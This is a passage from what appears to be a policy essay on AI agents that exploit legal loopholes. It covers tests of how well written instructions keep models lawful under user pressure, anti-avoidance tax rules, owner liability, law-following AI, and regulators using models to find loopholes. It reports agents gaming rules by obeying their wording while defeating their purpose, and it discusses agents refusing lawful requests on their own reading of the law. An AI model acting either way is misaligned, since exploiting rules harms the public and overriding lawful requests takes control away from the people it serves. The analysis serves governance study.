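Written instructions can improve compliance, but the effect varies widely between models. In Okamoto and colleagues' tests, telling agents to obey the law whatever a user asked raised compliance under pressure from employees by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, but by only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. When an employee cited an urgent deadline and the fine was small, the instruction fully restored compliance in only one of the 12 models. A company can use such instructions as a simple first step, but a regulator should not accept them as proof of compliance.

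### Rules against abusing the rules

Tax authorities have long dealt with people who follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel the tax advantage from such an arrangement. Canada adopted one in 1988. Deans Knight, a Canadian company, had about C$90 million in unused tax deductions, most of which it would have lost if an investor had taken control of it. An investor obtained much the same power without buying a majority of the votes. In 2023, about 15 years after the deal, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that this was abuse.

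The authorities don't always win. In 2021 the same court sided with a company that had used a Luxembourg address to avoid Canadian tax on a gain of more than C$380 million, because Canada's treaty with Luxembourg allowed it. Canada strengthened its rule in 2024 and added a penalty of 25% of the tax advantage. Court cases show which schemes such rules can stop, but not how many they deter.

A rule this broad also makes the law less predictable. Britain limits the problem by applying its rule only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and by having an independent panel give an opinion before the tax authority acts. Because the test is about the arrangement itself, a court could apply it to an agent-designed deal without first working out what the agent intended.

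A platform for agents could adopt a similar clause and have a panel decide cases within days. The platform could cancel any gain from an abusive scheme but penalize only those who repeat it after the panel publishes its decision. The tour company that booked holiday flats might then lose the extra beds but would not pay a fine for misjudging an unclear rule.

### Liable principals and law-abiding agents

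Liability gives principals a reason to choose agents that follow rules, and the choice matters because models differ so much. *SoK* discusses making the company that runs the agents' infrastructure, rather than each agent, responsible for identity and money-laundering checks. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a blockchain system that traces every agent to a human owner, who bears the sanctions. They argue that if owners are accountable and most of them are reasonable, the agents' collective behaviour will serve people. But the holiday flats can cause trouble even when every owner is reasonable and obeys the law, so liability works best against agents that break clear rules.

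Developers could also train agents to refuse illegal acts even when their principals would benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in 2025, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their argument. The law on human agents assumes that employees and representatives have their own duty to obey the law. That duty stops principals from profiting by having others do their illegal work. AI agents without such a duty would remove that protection.

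Agents that obey the law would help most when a principal orders a crime, and should also help when a target conflicts with a clear rule. They could still exploit legal loopholes unless they also follow the spirit of the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives a reason to want this, which is that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. However, people disagree about what many laws are for, and if agents refused lawful requests based on their own interpretation, their developers would gain a great deal of power. A sensible compromise is for agents to refuse clear violations and refer doubtful cases to their principals. People could still avoid both safeguards by using retrained open-weight models.

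### Can regulators keep up?

Governments can use the same tools to test a rule before it takes effect. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that searches for tax loopholes so that lawmakers can close them. The prototype uses a formal planning language, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that translating laws into code is costly.

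As a simple test of a draft rule on hotel bookings, the town could give the text to several different models, ask them to house as many guests as possible, and have people review the plans. This would probably have revealed the holiday-flat loophole. Using different models matters because copies of one model may all miss the same loophole. Even so, Liu and colleagues' trained model missed 39% of the known loopholes, so a test that finds no loopholes would not prove that a rule is safe.

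Checking the results may take longer than producing them. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed a step in each scheme so that it would fail, three advanced models still rated 12 to 20 of the 36 altered schemes at least viable. A tax office that relied on these models would waste many hours of expert time on schemes that fail. The problem is worse for the tax office, which wants to find every workable scheme, than for advisers, who need only one.

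Regulators have an advantage because they can require disclosure. US taxpayers must report certain schemes on a public list, and 29 of the 36 schemes in the study came from that list. One report can alert the authorities to a scheme that thousands of people are using. With disclosure rules and good access to models, regulators have a reasonable chance of finding loopholes soon after firms do.

Closing loopholes quickly is harder. If a loophole costs $1 million a day and a new law takes 18 months, the loss is about $550 million. Britain sometimes announces that a change to tax law will apply from the day of the announcement, which stops the loss before Parliament has passed the change. A supervisor of agent markets could have a similar power to close a loophole for 60 days. The change would then lapse unless a legislature or an independent board approved it.

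Quick fixes can also fail if they change only a rule's wording. When Liu and colleagues extended their training to 100 rounds of exploits and new rules, the model kept finding loopholes, often by adapting the same trick to the latest wording. Frequent changes also burden honest firms. In the LLM Economist simulations, changing tax rates too often reduced welfare. It would be better to let supervisors adjust fees and limits quickly within a published range, and to change definitions and penalties more slowly.

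### Competition between countries

A country can attract business with lower taxes or weaker rules. Sweden's tax on share trading drove much of that trading to London, and Argentina hopes to attract automated companies. The average official corporate tax rate across the countries that the OECD tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in 2023, and competition for investment is one likely reason.

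More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, other countries can collect the missing €10 million, before some deductions. The group therefore gains little from the low rate, and the low-tax country might as well collect the money itself. The tax can work without every country taking part. But the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt groups based in the United States from the main top-up charges, so a powerful country can still weaken such a scheme.

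Countries could protect their rules for agents by setting conditions for selling in their markets. For example, an agent registered anywhere could sell to European customers if it had a named principal who could be sued in Europe, kept records in a common format and held enough money to cover likely claims. Registering in a country with weaker rules would then have less advantage, because the agent would still need to meet these conditions to reach European customers. The conditions would not stop agents that trade only with each other or attack systems without permission.

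A good argument against making every country's rules the same is that nobody yet knows which measures work, and a mistake shared by all countries would be harder to notice and correct than one made by a single country. Shared minimum rules are easiest to justify for identifying principals, keeping records and helping other countries investigate, because a gap in one country makes enforcement harder everywhere else. Countries can more safely differ on auctions, missions and taxes on local purchases, and compare the results.
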